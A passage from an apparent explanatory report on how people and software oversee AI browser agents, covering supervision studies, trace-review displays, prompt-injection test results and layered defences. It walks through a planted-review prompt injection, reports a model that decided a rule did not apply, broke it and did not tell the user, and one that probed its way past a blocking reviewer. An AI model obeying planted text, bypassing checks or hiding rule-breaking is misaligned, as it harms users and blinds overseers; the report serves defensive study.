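| Forced registration | 40.0 | 25.0 | Asked the user |
| Bait and switch | 70.0 | 91.7 | Avoided it |
| Extra item in the basket | 70.0 | 100 | Avoided it |
| Repeated interruptions | 83.3 | 100 | Avoided it |
| Emotional pressure | 83.3 | 100 | Avoided it |
| Visual emphasis on one option | 90.9 | 100 | Avoided it |
| Claims of scarcity | 90.9 | 100 | Avoided it |
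| Claims about what other people chose | 100 | 90.9 | Avoided it |
| Added steps, too many options, urgency, shaming | 100 | 100 | Avoided them |

Tang and colleagues write that supervision made people less likely to fall for dark patterns in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show an improvement in only ten. In four others, everyone avoided the dark pattern with or without the agent, and in the remaining two, people did worse when supervising the agent.

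Averaged over all 16 patterns, avoidance rose from 72% to 85%. The results for individual patterns are much less certain because, judging from the percentages, each group had only 10 to 12 people. For bad defaults, about four of 12 people avoided the trap alone and eight of 10 did so as supervisors. For forced registration, about four of 10 avoided it alone and three of 12 as supervisors, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

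Some of the improvement also came from the agent rather than the supervisors. Avoidance under supervision averaged 98% on the 11 sites where Operator had avoided the trap by itself. If the videos showed the same behaviour, supervisors only had to let them play. Avoidance averaged 54% on the five sites where Operator had left the decision to the user, so nearly all the failures under supervision happened there. People working alone avoided only 33% of the traps on those five sites, so the agent may have helped by drawing attention to the decision.

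Users may miss a problem even when the agent asks for their approval. Participants, for example, were used to websites that demand an account and accepted forced registration as normal practice. If the agent asks users to approve something that looks normal, they will probably say yes.

The way the study counted success also made supervision look more effective. Participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, and this counted as avoiding the dark pattern even if they hadn't noticed the pattern. By that measure, a supervisor who refused every purchase would score 100% without buying anything. Refusing was also easy because participants used fictional personal details and didn't need the product.

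In another respect, the recorded video may have made supervision look worse than it is. A participant who noticed that the agent had ticked an unwanted box could only reject the agent's work. In a real watch mode, they could take over the browser, untick the box and let the agent finish.

### What watchers miss

Supervisors tended to check only what the agent had chosen. Four participants said they paid attention only to the item it had selected, and two others inspected only the tab it had opened. One participant accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then went back to the site and realised they might be too small. Participants reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of tasks they did alone. The difference is small, but it suggests that people didn't avoid more traps by becoming more alert to them.

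They also had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan on one side of the screen and its actions in the browser on the other, a layout that many agent products use. Eight people described switching back and forth and often missing actions because the page changed so quickly. Some stopped switching and followed only the plan, which would never show a pre-ticked box.

Thirteen people had to guess why the agent had made a choice, and one, for example, assumed it had picked the cheapest product. Tang and colleagues argue that this guesswork took attention away from the website. They recommend marking the live page to show which sections the agent read, which options it considered and which suspicious features it found.

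Participants were happy to let the agent fill in forms or search through settings, but wanted to make purchasing decisions themselves. One suggested that the agent present its top three choices.

Several of the same researchers later compared different ways of overseeing computer-use agents (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). According to the summary in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), the choice of strategy had more effect on how many problematic actions users were exposed to than on their ability to correct them. Preventing such actions may therefore be more useful than relying on the user to spot them.

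### Returning to a finished task

Most people don't want to watch an agent work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with Magentic-UI to examine how well people can instead check an agent's work from its trace. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

The first study seems to use the same sessions as the Magentic-UI user study by Mozannar and colleagues. Participants ran three tasks at once so that they would have to leave each one and come back to it. They could step in at any time, so the results reflect how the person and the agent performed together.

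| Task | Wrong results, out of completed attempts |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to an online basket | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

The researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors, so these rates don't represent ordinary use, and the errors themselves are more informative. In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items as added, and the participant believed the log, but the basket contained only two.

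In the aquarium task, a family of two adults and children aged five and two wanted to compare annual passes with daily tickets for four visits. In six of the 12 attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three of those six users noticed, and none of the three got the right answer.

The agent had made other assumptions too. Ticket prices varied by day, and of the three people who noticed this, one wanted the average price, one the highest price and one weekend prices only. Washington residents paid less, but the agent assumed the family lived elsewhere. Two participants noticed the assumption, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching. The agent then failed to produce the resident prices they asked for.

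The agent's assumption about residency seems to have depended on the website's layout. Visitors had to tick a box to get the aquarium's resident price, and the agent consistently left the box unticked. The Seattle Children's Museum site listed all its prices on one page, and there the agent consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington. A user who saw only the final saving had no reason to suspect either choice.

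Many participants looked mainly at the final result and investigated further only if something seemed wrong. Some had doubts but dismissed them. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the official aquarium website, but decided to trust it anyway.

Accepting a flawed result is overreliance when the user doesn't know about the flaw, as with the estimated youth price. One person saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and considered that good enough, which isn't overreliance.

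### Three summaries of the same kind of work

Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) measured this problem in 96 runs by web agents. The average run had 12.3 steps, but only 3.1 contained anything a reviewer needed to verify the answer. The rest were mostly loading, scrolling, failed actions and abandoned searches.

For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter summaries:

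- A **flowchart** showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- A **cited explanation** described the answer and the process in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- A **specification** listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, and the assumptions the agent had made.

Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether answers from finished runs were correct. They could still open the full trace. The researchers wrote the summaries by hand, which let them test the designs before building software to produce them.

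| | Flowchart | Citations | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Right answers accepted | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time spent on a wrong answer | 7.1 minutes | 4.9 minutes | 9.0 minutes |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgments. Each design had its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so the specification may have done better because its errors were easier to spot. People also spent the most time with it, which could have helped. The study is better evidence for why people accepted wrong answers than for the size of the differences between designs.

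### Why a reasonable process misleads

Half of the participants justified accepting a wrong answer by citing the agent's process. One wrote that the process looked reasonable and that they might have done much the same. The flowchart, which emphasized the process most, also had the lowest catch rate.

A reasonable process is weak evidence because right and wrong runs often share it. "Opened the museum's site, chose Saturday, selected two tickets and paid" describes a correct purchase. It also describes one in which the agent meant to click Saturday but clicked Sunday. Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence $E$ should change a reviewer's mind:

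$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid E)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{right})}{P(E\mid\text{wrong})}$$

The last fraction compares how often the evidence appears in right runs and in wrong runs. As an invented example, suppose an agent is right 70% of the time, and its process looks reasonable in 95% of right runs and 85% of wrong ones. Seeing a reasonable-looking process should then raise the reviewer's confidence only from 70% to 72%.

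Checking the date on the museum's confirmation is much more useful than reading the account of the process. If the date matches the request in 99% of correct runs and 30% of wrong ones, a match raises the reviewer's confidence that the run was correct to 89%, and a mismatch lowers it to 3%. The date also takes a few seconds to read, while the account may take minutes.

The presence of evidence can mislead people in a similar way. Some participants accepted wrong answers because every criterion they could think of came with a supporting screenshot. Several hadn't opened all the screenshots, and others believed they had checked thoroughly but had missed something.

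People checking an agent's work still need some information about its process. This information helped one participant notice that the agent, looking for hikes recommended by people with children, had never checked whether the hike reviewers had children. A description of the process can reveal a missing step, but it is much less likely to reveal that the agent did a step badly. People also found the specification confusing without the surrounding process. They went back to the full trace eight times when using the specification, compared with four times with the flowchart and two with the citations.

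### A faster review that caught no more errors

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Selecting a requirement or assumption opened the relevant screenshot or passage, with the important part highlighted.

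Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this display and four with one that closely resembled the original Magentic-UI. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' $g$, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations:

$$g=J\,\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{new}}-\bar{x}_{\text{old}}}{s}$$

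Here $\bar{x}_{\text{new}}$ and $\bar{x}_{\text{old}}$ are the average results with the new and old displays, and $s$ is the typical spread of individual results. The factor $J$ is slightly below 1 and corrects for small samples' tendency to exaggerate effects. By convention, a $g$ of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, whatever its sign.

People took an average of 271 seconds to identify a wrong answer with the old display and 230 seconds with the new one. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the difference is −0.67 standard deviations, or −0.65 after the correction. The negative sign means people were faster with the new display.

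| | Old display | New display | Hedges' $g$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The intervals are wide because the study was small. The new display could have improved accuracy a lot or reduced it somewhat, and even the gain in speed is uncertain.

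The averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new display's checklist didn't help them catch the agent's mistakes. Accuracy rose slightly only because they accepted all 24 right answers with the new display, up from 22 with the old one. The checklist may have reassured them when the agent was right.

The new display also made people's confidence less informative. With the old display, people who accepted an answer gave an average confidence of 5.1 when it was right and 3.6 when it was wrong, so low confidence was a useful sign of an error. With the new display, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8, so how sure people felt no longer helped them decide whether to check again. This comparison includes only 11 missed errors per display, but the effect on confidence is the only one in the table whose interval excludes zero.

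The green ticks are one likely cause. They were based on the agent's reasoning, so if the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a tick. Participants also tended to check parts with a clear answer, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. They could confirm that a sum was correct without noticing that one of the prices in it was a guess.

Participants could use the web, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays. Redoing the task is a reliable way to check an answer, but it loses most of the time the agent was supposed to save. Several participants said they wouldn't go to so much trouble in everyday life.

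### Newer experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested a different way of reviewing a web agent's work, called *HANSEL*. It uses a language model to find the pages that an answer depends on, then reopens them as live pages with the agent's searches and filters still in place and the relevant parts highlighted in red. In one task, the user wanted the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent had searched in Highland Park. The reviewer could see the wrong location on the page, change it and get the right result without starting again.

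Fourteen people checked eight answers each, half of them wrong, and had to submit the correct answer. They used *HANSEL* for four and a standard chat display with source links for the other four. Both displays included the full trace.

| | Standard display | *HANSEL* |
|---|---|---|
| Time, when the submitted answer was correct | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Correct answers submitted overall | 75.0% | 82.1% |
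| Correct answers submitted when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 6.1 |

The gains in speed and confidence were statistically significant, but the gain in accuracy was not. The accuracy gain amounted to correcting 19 of the agent's 28 wrong answers instead of 17. Microsoft's study found a similar result with a different design and different participants. Both studies are too small to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy.

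The way participants checked the agent's work may partly explain why they didn't catch more mistakes. With the standard display, some people began by ignoring the agent's work and doing the task themselves on the web. With *HANSEL*, nobody in the successful trials started that way, and almost everyone began with the pages the software had selected. This saves time when the selection is good. But in a separate test the software missed about 14% of the pages that human annotators considered necessary, and a reviewer who looks only at the selected pages can't see what is missing. Some participants checked only whether the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were correct.

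People may also understand an agent's trace better without catching more errors. In *AgentGUI* (2026), a new interface raised eight people's accuracy on questions about what an agent had done from 80% to 93%. But the participants knew from the questions what to look for, whereas a user reviewing a museum booking doesn't know whether the date or the price is wrong, or whether there is a mistake at all.

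*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested what prompts people to look more closely. In the study, 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that the available checks didn't reveal, and sometimes had a defect that made the checks fail visibly. People readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others misinterpreted evidence of the defect.

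Browser agents can also make mistakes without showing an error. If an agent books a museum visit for Sunday instead of Saturday, the confirmation looks the same except for the date. But people might be better at catching mistakes in a museum booking than in code.

Interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before the experiment suggest that people also check an agent less closely as it proves reliable. One of the 12 interviewees described checking a system's work at first and then stopping once it seemed to do a good job. Participants in the two experiments that compared displays for web agents knew that their job was to judge the answers, half of which were wrong. People who use a mostly reliable agent at home will probably catch a smaller share of its errors than those participants did, much as approval fatigue makes people less careful with requests.

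### What a trace should show

Showing more detail alone is unlikely to help people catch mistakes. Some software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped the reasoning that agents displayed because there was too much of it or it took too much attention. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends organising an agent's actions by goal instead of in chronological order. A user who cares about the date, for example, could then go directly to the actions related to it.

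For the museum errand, a review screen based on Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' specification might look like this:

| What the user asked for | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two tickets | Met | Quantity on the museum's confirmation |
| Saturday | Contradicted | The confirmation gives Sunday's date |
| Access to the special exhibition | Not found | Neither the ticket page nor the confirmation mentions it |

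Below the table, the screen would list the agent's assumptions, for example that neither visitor is a student and that the user doesn't mind which entry time they get.

**Evidence for each requirement** can show the reviewer that the agent is wrong. Like the details in an approval request, it should come from the website and not from the agent's notes. In the failed pizza order, a picture of the basket would have shown two items where the log listed three. Software can list the requirements before the agent starts, so that they are less likely to be changed to fit what the agent did.

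**What the agent did not find** needs its own label. If the aquarium answer had been marked "youth price not found, estimated", the users could have decided whether an estimate was good enough. One participant preferred the specification because it showed what the agent couldn't find, while the other designs made answers look more certain than the evidence justified. *HANSEL* can also reveal when an agent answers from its own general knowledge. One agent did this when asked for a wheelchair-accessible bar near a museum in Philadelphia. There were no pages to show, and the empty screen would have warned the user.

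**Assumptions** show the reviewer where the agent could have chosen differently. Participants praised this part of the design, and some used it to find errors. Listing assumptions also lets the agent make minor choices without interrupting the user for each one. But a long list would bring back the original problem, so one participant suggested putting the most important assumptions first. Two participants treated a very short list as a warning that something was missing. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether software can pick out which decisions in a long run are consequential enough for a user to verify.

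A user who disagrees with an assumption needs a way to change it, such as switching to the aquarium's resident prices without repeating the whole search. If the tickets are non-refundable, the user would have to see the list of assumptions before payment.

The display that failed to help people catch more errors already had these features, so they are not enough by themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both suggest adding prompts that make people think before they accept an answer. For instance, the museum screen could show the confirmation and ask the user which day it gives before showing any ticks. Neither group tested this, and users might find it irritating for a routine purchase.

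*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that tests of oversight should measure detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental effort and recovery. Users' impressions are a poor substitute for these measures. Participants rated *HANSEL* 4.0 out of 5 for identifying problems, compared with 2.6 for the standard display, but it led to only two more corrections in 28 attempts. To find out whether its review screen works, a company should plant errors in finished tasks and count how many its users find.

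## What can software check in the person's place?

Software can check every page an agent reads and every action it proposes without tiring. It is most useful against prompt injection, which a person watching the screen may be unable to notice. In the best results published in 2026, automated checks stopped every attack in the test. They are less reliable at catching an agent that does more than the user asked, and they can't determine personal preferences, such as which exhibition the user would enjoy.

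### Why browser agents are exposed

A prompt injection is text planted for an agent to follow as if it came from the user. It could be on a malicious site, in an advertisement or in a customer review. Suppose a visitor review on the museum's website includes an instruction for AI agents to add a gift card for a stranger to the basket. A person would ignore it, but an agent's model receives the review along with the user's request and has to work out which words are instructions. Training makes models better at this, but they can still get it wrong.

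The user's logins make such a mistake more serious. Browsers normally enforce the same-origin policy, a rule that stops one website from reading another's data, so the museum's page can't read the email open in the next tab. An agent that works on both sites can carry information between them. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) reports that University of Washington researchers found this weakness in four of the seven agent browsers they tested.

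Someone supervising the agent may never see the text an attacker has planted, and the agent's next action can look normal. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that when such an attack makes an agent leak data, the log shows only a successful, authorised command. Attackers also don't need to choose their victims, since planted text on a public page can affect any agent that reads it.

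### How often attacks succeed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives the most detailed figures for browser agents. Anthropic tested its models in 129 environments, each containing an attack written by professional security testers. The attacker had ten attempts in each environment, and a program checked whether the agent had done what the attacker wanted.

Anthropic ran the test with no safeguards and again with "auto mode", which scans what the agent reads for planted instructions and blocks potentially dangerous actions. The table shows the results for models with reasoning turned on.

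| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Environments with at least one success, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |

Without safeguards, about 406 of the 1,290 attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, but only one did with auto mode on. The models' own resistance to attack also varied widely, and the more capable models weren't always safer. Mythos 5 was almost as easy to attack as Opus 4.8, while Sonnet 5 resisted best.

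The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* points out that the result of zero successful attacks in 129 environments applies only with auto mode on, and that OpenAI had acknowledged in December that the problem may never be fully solved. Even if the environments were a random sample of the attacks an agent might meet, the agent could still fall for up to 2.3% of them, at the usual 95% confidence level. Real attackers will also look for methods that no sample contains.

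It matters a lot whether attackers can adapt by seeing how the agent responds and trying again. Anthropic lists the browser test as adaptive but describes the attacks as a curated set, so it is unclear how far the testers could refine them against auto mode. The test was harsher than ordinary browsing in one respect, because Anthropic chose environments where the agent always saw the attack.

Attackers succeeded more often against an earlier model when they could keep trying. VentureBeat reported in February that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have reached 86% within ten attempts. Almost every attempt must therefore have failed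 in some scenarios, while attackers succeeded quickly in others.

Anthropic's July tests of computer use also allowed 200 attempts per scenario, and an attack tool from the security company Gray Swan improved its attacks on those same scenarios. The tool succeeded in one of 14 scenarios against Opus 5 and seven of 14 against Opus 4.8, a clear improvement, though 14 scenarios is a small sample.

In a benchmark comparison that Anthropic ran, other companies' models were easier to attack than its own Opus 5. The benchmark, which Gray Swan built with Anthropic, other developers and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, contains 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. An attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were fixed in advance, so nobody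 could adapt them to the model under test. They covered coding and other tool use as well as computer use. All three companies have since released newer models or products.

### Two sets of defences

Google and Anthropic both combine several kinds of protection. Parker (2025) described Google's design in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, shortly before Google's browser agent launched. Anthropic explained the protections for Claude Duet in October 2026, and Help Net Security summarised them.

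| What the software controls | Google's agent in Chrome | Claude Duet |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent works | The user's own browser | A separate virtual machine in the cloud |
| Which sites it can use | Sites relevant to the task | Any online seller |
| What it reads | A classifier checks every page | Defences against planted instructions |
| Passwords | The password manager fills them in, if the user agrees | An encrypted form bypasses the model |
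| What it sends | Data can go only to sites where the agent may act | A classifier checks messages and uploads |
| Each proposed action | A second model compares it with the user's goal | A separate check compares it with the user's intent |
| Payment | The agent tries to pause for the user | The user must approve |

The museum purchase, with the planted review on the page, passes through all of these on its way to the payment.

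### Limits on what the agent can reach

Duet's virtual machine is a **sandbox**. The museum's code runs there instead of on the user's computer, and the agent can control the browser only through commands such as opening a page, clicking and typing. A sandbox limits the damage from an attacker, a careless user or the agent's own mistakes. It can also reduce the need for approval requests, which fell by 84% when Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code.

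But a sandbox wouldn't stop the agent from buying the gift card on the museum's site. Isolation can also make an agent harder to oversee. Businesses found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine that runs Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Containment can also fail, as Anthropic and other developers found in some of their own tests in 2026.

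Chrome's agent works in a browser where the user may be logged in to many accounts, so Google relies more on **site limits**. A separate component decides which sites are relevant to the task. It doesn't see untrusted web content, so the planted review can't directly persuade it to add a site. In the full design, it keeps two lists:

- On the first are sites the agent may only read, such as a newspaper with a review of the exhibition.
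- On the second are sites where it may also click and type, such as the museum and its payment provider.

The user's email would be on neither list, so the agent couldn't read it or send anything from it. If the museum's page contains an advertisement from an unrelated site, Chrome doesn't show it to the model. Google started with a simpler version that uses only the second list, and planned to adjust the system once it saw how the limits affected real tasks.

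Site limits don't help with the planted review, because it is on the museum's own page. A list of allowed sites that a user or employer writes in advance has the same problem. It may also be too strict, such as when the museum sends buyers to a payment company that isn't on the list.

Allowing a site can also permit more than the person intended. Anthropic learned this when an outside researcher showed that files could leave Cowork through a service on its approved list. Cowork's filter had checked which service received the data, but not whose account. Anthropic now suggests treating approval of a site as permission to use everything it offers. By that standard, a shop that only sells tickets is safer to allow than a site where anyone can receive files.

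Something other than the agent needs to enforce these limits. In Anthropic's internal use, a near-final version of Opus 5 reasoned that a rule in its instructions didn't really apply, fetched a web page by a method the rule prohibited, and didn't tell the user. Such cases made up less than 0.01% of the activity Anthropic monitored, but a browser that blocks the page works however the model interprets the rule.

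### Checks on what comes in and goes out

While Chrome's agent is choosing its next action, a classifier checks the page for text meant to manipulate the agent. If the classifier detects the planted review, it blocks any action based on that review. Parker acknowledges that the classifier can't catch everything.

Such layers differ in how much protection they add. In an earlier Anthropic test of Claude Opus 4.5 in the browser, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time with no safeguards, 7.6% with the company's older safeguards, and 1.4% with improved ones. A product description that mentions "prompt injection defences" could refer to safeguards like the older ones or the improved ones.

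If the museum requires a login, both products keep the **password** away from the model, so no one can trick the model into revealing it. Chrome asks the user before signing in through Google's password manager. Duet's user types the password into a form in the Claude app, which encrypts it and sends it straight to the cloud browser. Duet also can't read the browser's cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in.

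As with a login handoff, the agent can still misuse the account afterwards. Criminals can also imitate the form. Anthropic warns users that real requests appear only in the Claude app or on claude.ai, during a sign-in the user has started.

The checkout form then asks for the visitor's name and email address. A **data classifier** checks what Duet is about to send, including file uploads, for sensitive information. It should let an email address through to the museum and stop a bank statement. Anthropic says the classifier may miss sensitive details or flag harmless messages. The task is hard partly because whether a detail is a leak depends on where it is sent. The user's home address, for example, belongs in a delivery form but not in a public review.

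In the design that Parker describes, Chrome has no such classifier but restricts where data can go. Besides using the site lists, the browser lets the agent open an address that the agent wrote itself only if the address is known and public. Because this rule is fixed, persuasive text on a page can't override it. But the rule applies regardless of what the data is, so it wouldn't stop the agent from giving the museum more personal information than it needs.

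### A second model that checks each action

Before Chrome carries out an action, a second model, which Google calls the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the action serves the user's goal. The critic receives a description of the action but not the web page. If the user asked to "buy two tickets for Saturday" and the agent proposes to add a gift card to the basket, the critic can veto the action. The agent then gets feedback and has to try something else. After repeated failures, it can hand control back to the user.

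Keeping the critic away from the page protects it from the planted review, but also limits what it can check. If the gift card got into the basket unnoticed and the agent now proposes to click "Pay", that click fits the request. Unless the description includes the contents of the basket, the critic cannot detect that there is an extra item or that the tickets are for Sunday. Giving the critic the whole page would fix this, but would expose it to the same text that misled the agent.

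As a compromise, ordinary software could extract a few facts from the checkout, such as the date, the items and the total, and pass only those to the critic. Neither company describes doing this for purchases. The method would work best on sites that present these facts in a standard form.

Duet's check, like its approval requests, happens outside the model that performs the task. Both products also involve the user before the payment. Duet makes this a firm rule, while Parker says only that Chrome's agent "will try to pause", presumably because software first has to recognise the step as a payment. Chrome also has a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, that the agent can't open without permission, but a museum's site is unlikely to be on it.

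If every earlier layer has missed the gift card, the approval request is the last chance to catch it, provided the request lists what is in the basket.

### Misses and false alarms

Checkers seem better at stopping attacks than at stopping an agent that goes beyond what the user asked for while trying to complete the task. Auto mode in Claude Code catches about 83% of these "overeager" actions. In the browser test, it stopped all but one of the roughly 400 attacks that would have worked on Opus 4.8. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but a difference in this direction makes sense. If the task is to buy museum tickets, sending a stranger a gift card is clearly unrelated, while creating a museum account to get through the checkout looks like part of the job.

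Anthropic gives the 83% without a rate of false alarms, and the number is hard to interpret without one. A checker that blocked everything would catch 100%. Suppose a share $b$ of an agent's actions are bad, and the checker flags a share $s$ of the bad ones and a share $f$ of the good ones. The share of its warnings that are justified is then

$$\frac{b\,s}{b\,s + (1-b)\,f}$$

Suppose 10 of 1,000 actions are bad and the checker catches 83% of them. If it also flags 2% of the good actions, it produces about 28 warnings, of which 20 are false alarms. If it flags only 0.2% of the good actions, it produces about 10 warnings, of which two are false alarms. At the 2% rate, if the product passed every warning to the user, users would learn that most warnings are false, and approval fatigue would return. If the product instead blocked every flagged action without asking, the agent would fail at tasks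 it could have completed.

False alarms can also lead an agent to work around the checker. In one case from Anthropic's internal monitoring, software that reviews code changes wrongly blocked an early version of Opus 5. The model worked out what had triggered the block and looked for a way past it. It was trying to finish the user's task, but the same behavior would be a problem in an agent whose payments someone had blocked for a good reason.

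Outsiders know less about how well Chrome's checks work. Parker explains the design in detail but doesn't say how many attacks succeed or how many legitimate actions the checks block. Google does test them. Its *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes an artificial copy of the web, with thousands of simulated sites, where the company can run its agent without risk to real sites. The simulated sites appear under the real sites' addresses, so the agent is less likely to detect the test and behave differently. Google also offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach of the agent's security boundaries.

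### Can a checking model replace the user?

The main argument for automated checks is that people's attention lapses, while software applies the same checks to the thousandth action as to the first. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, launched its own checking model to counter approval fatigue. Software can also examine hidden text and technical commands that most users couldn't evaluate even if they were paying attention.

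Wang and colleagues argue that people are still indispensable, partly because a checking model can be attacked in the same way as the agent it guards. They also cite evidence that models trained as judges become much less accurate on material unlike their training data, and a new attack is likely to be unlike that data.

How serious this is depends on whether the agent and the checker make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two layers misses a share $m$ of attacks. The share that gets past both is

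$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two layers' misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both layers always miss the same attacks. If each layer misses 10% of attacks, 1% get through both when the misses are unrelated and 4.6% when the correlation is 0.4. When it is 1, the full 10% get through and the second layer adds nothing.

Google and Anthropic both try to make their layers less likely to fail on the same attacks by giving each layer different information. In Anthropic's auto mode, one layer checks what comes in and the other checks what goes out. Google's critic never sees the web page, but Google built both the critic and the agent with Gemini, so they may share some weaknesses. Parker says that web content can't poison the critic "directly", but a misled agent might still mislead it through the action it proposes. Still, the results for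 auto mode suggest that layers of this kind can fail on largely different attacks. Wang and colleagues found no product that used a model to check the user's intent, but Google had described its critic four months before their survey.

Their other main argument, that only users know what they want, is much harder to answer. A checker compares actions with the user's request, so it can't fill in what the request leaves out. A better model might predict what the user wants more accurately from past behaviour, but the checker would then be relying on predictions too.

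The user's request can also cause the harm. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code harmful instructions. Claude sent secret login details to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. Checking the agent's actions against the user's intent helps little here, because the instructions came from the user. Asking that user for approval might not have helped either. Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have done the same as Claude, and concludes that only limits on what the agent could read and where it could send data would have worked.

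Wang and colleagues also favour limits that people set directly, such as a rule that an agent may read only one folder. Software can enforce such a rule exactly, without interpreting anyone's intentions. But most users won't write many rules, and in one system they discuss, a language model generated only 71% of the rules needed.

A few simple rules could still cover much of the museum errand. If the user set a $60 limit and the browser or payment card enforced it, the agent could not buy a $100 gift card, whatever the review contained and however the models interpreted it. But a $5 donation could fall within the limit.

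## Can one person oversee agents that work unattended or in numbers?

One person can oversee several unattended agents if each rarely needs attention and can do little damage between checks. If each agent needs a few minutes an hour, about twenty will take up all of one person's time. It is less clear how well people judge an agent's work after months of barely watching it. The best data on how oversight changes with experience come from programmers using a coding agent.

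### When the agent has to call the user back

The user of a background agent is away while it works and can't stop mistakes they don't see, so oversight during the task depends mostly on the agent recognising that it needs help.

Mistakes can also pile up while the user is away. Suppose an agent files 12 receipts an hour under the wrong heading. A user who checks every five minutes finds one misfiled receipt each time, while a user who returns after eight hours finds 96.

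When the agent asks for input, a user who hasn't been watching has to work out what has happened. Someone who watched the museum purchase knows that the agent chose 11:00 because the earlier times were sold out, but a user who gets the approval request during a meeting sees only "11:00" and has to decide whether to trust it.

### How Muse, Dots and Duet stay in touch

According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse keeps working after the user closes the app and returns when something changes or it needs approval. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports that Dots can send messages about progress, questions and decisions. Anthropic's Claude Duet sends a summary every morning, then checks the user's connected apps every few hours and gets in touch only if something needs the user's input, according to NDTV Profit. Users can tell Duet what to notify them about and how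 often, according to Mynavi News.

| | Muse | Dots | Claude Duet |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it contacts the user | Something changes, or it needs approval | It has progress to report, a question or a decision for the user | Every morning, when something needs the user, and when a job is done |
| What it may do without a request | Make suggestions | Read connected apps and save private notes | Check connected apps and draft replies |
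| What it may do during a task | Use a browser and fill in forms, with approval for sensitive actions | Use a browser and connected apps, within the user's rules | Use a browser and connected apps, with approval for sensitive actions |
| What the user can review | A record of past and planned actions | Current work, things it is watching and recent results | A task list |
| Whether the user can see its browser | Apparently, at least when typing a password | Yes, at any time | Not at launch |

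The entry on Muse's browser is an inference from Meta's statement that people can type passwords into the browser themselves.

Dots have the clearest limit on unprompted work. They can't send messages or control a browser during it, even if the user's rules say they can, as Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* explains. If a dot reads an email with planted instructions overnight, it can't reply to the attacker during that research, but it could save a misleading note and rely on it in a later task. The usual safety checks would apply to that task, but the user would have trouble finding the note because they can't view or edit a dot's individual memories.

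Duet checks for updates on a schedule, and Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Duet AI agent to manage work in the background* notes that Duet can misjudge urgency and miss updates between checks.

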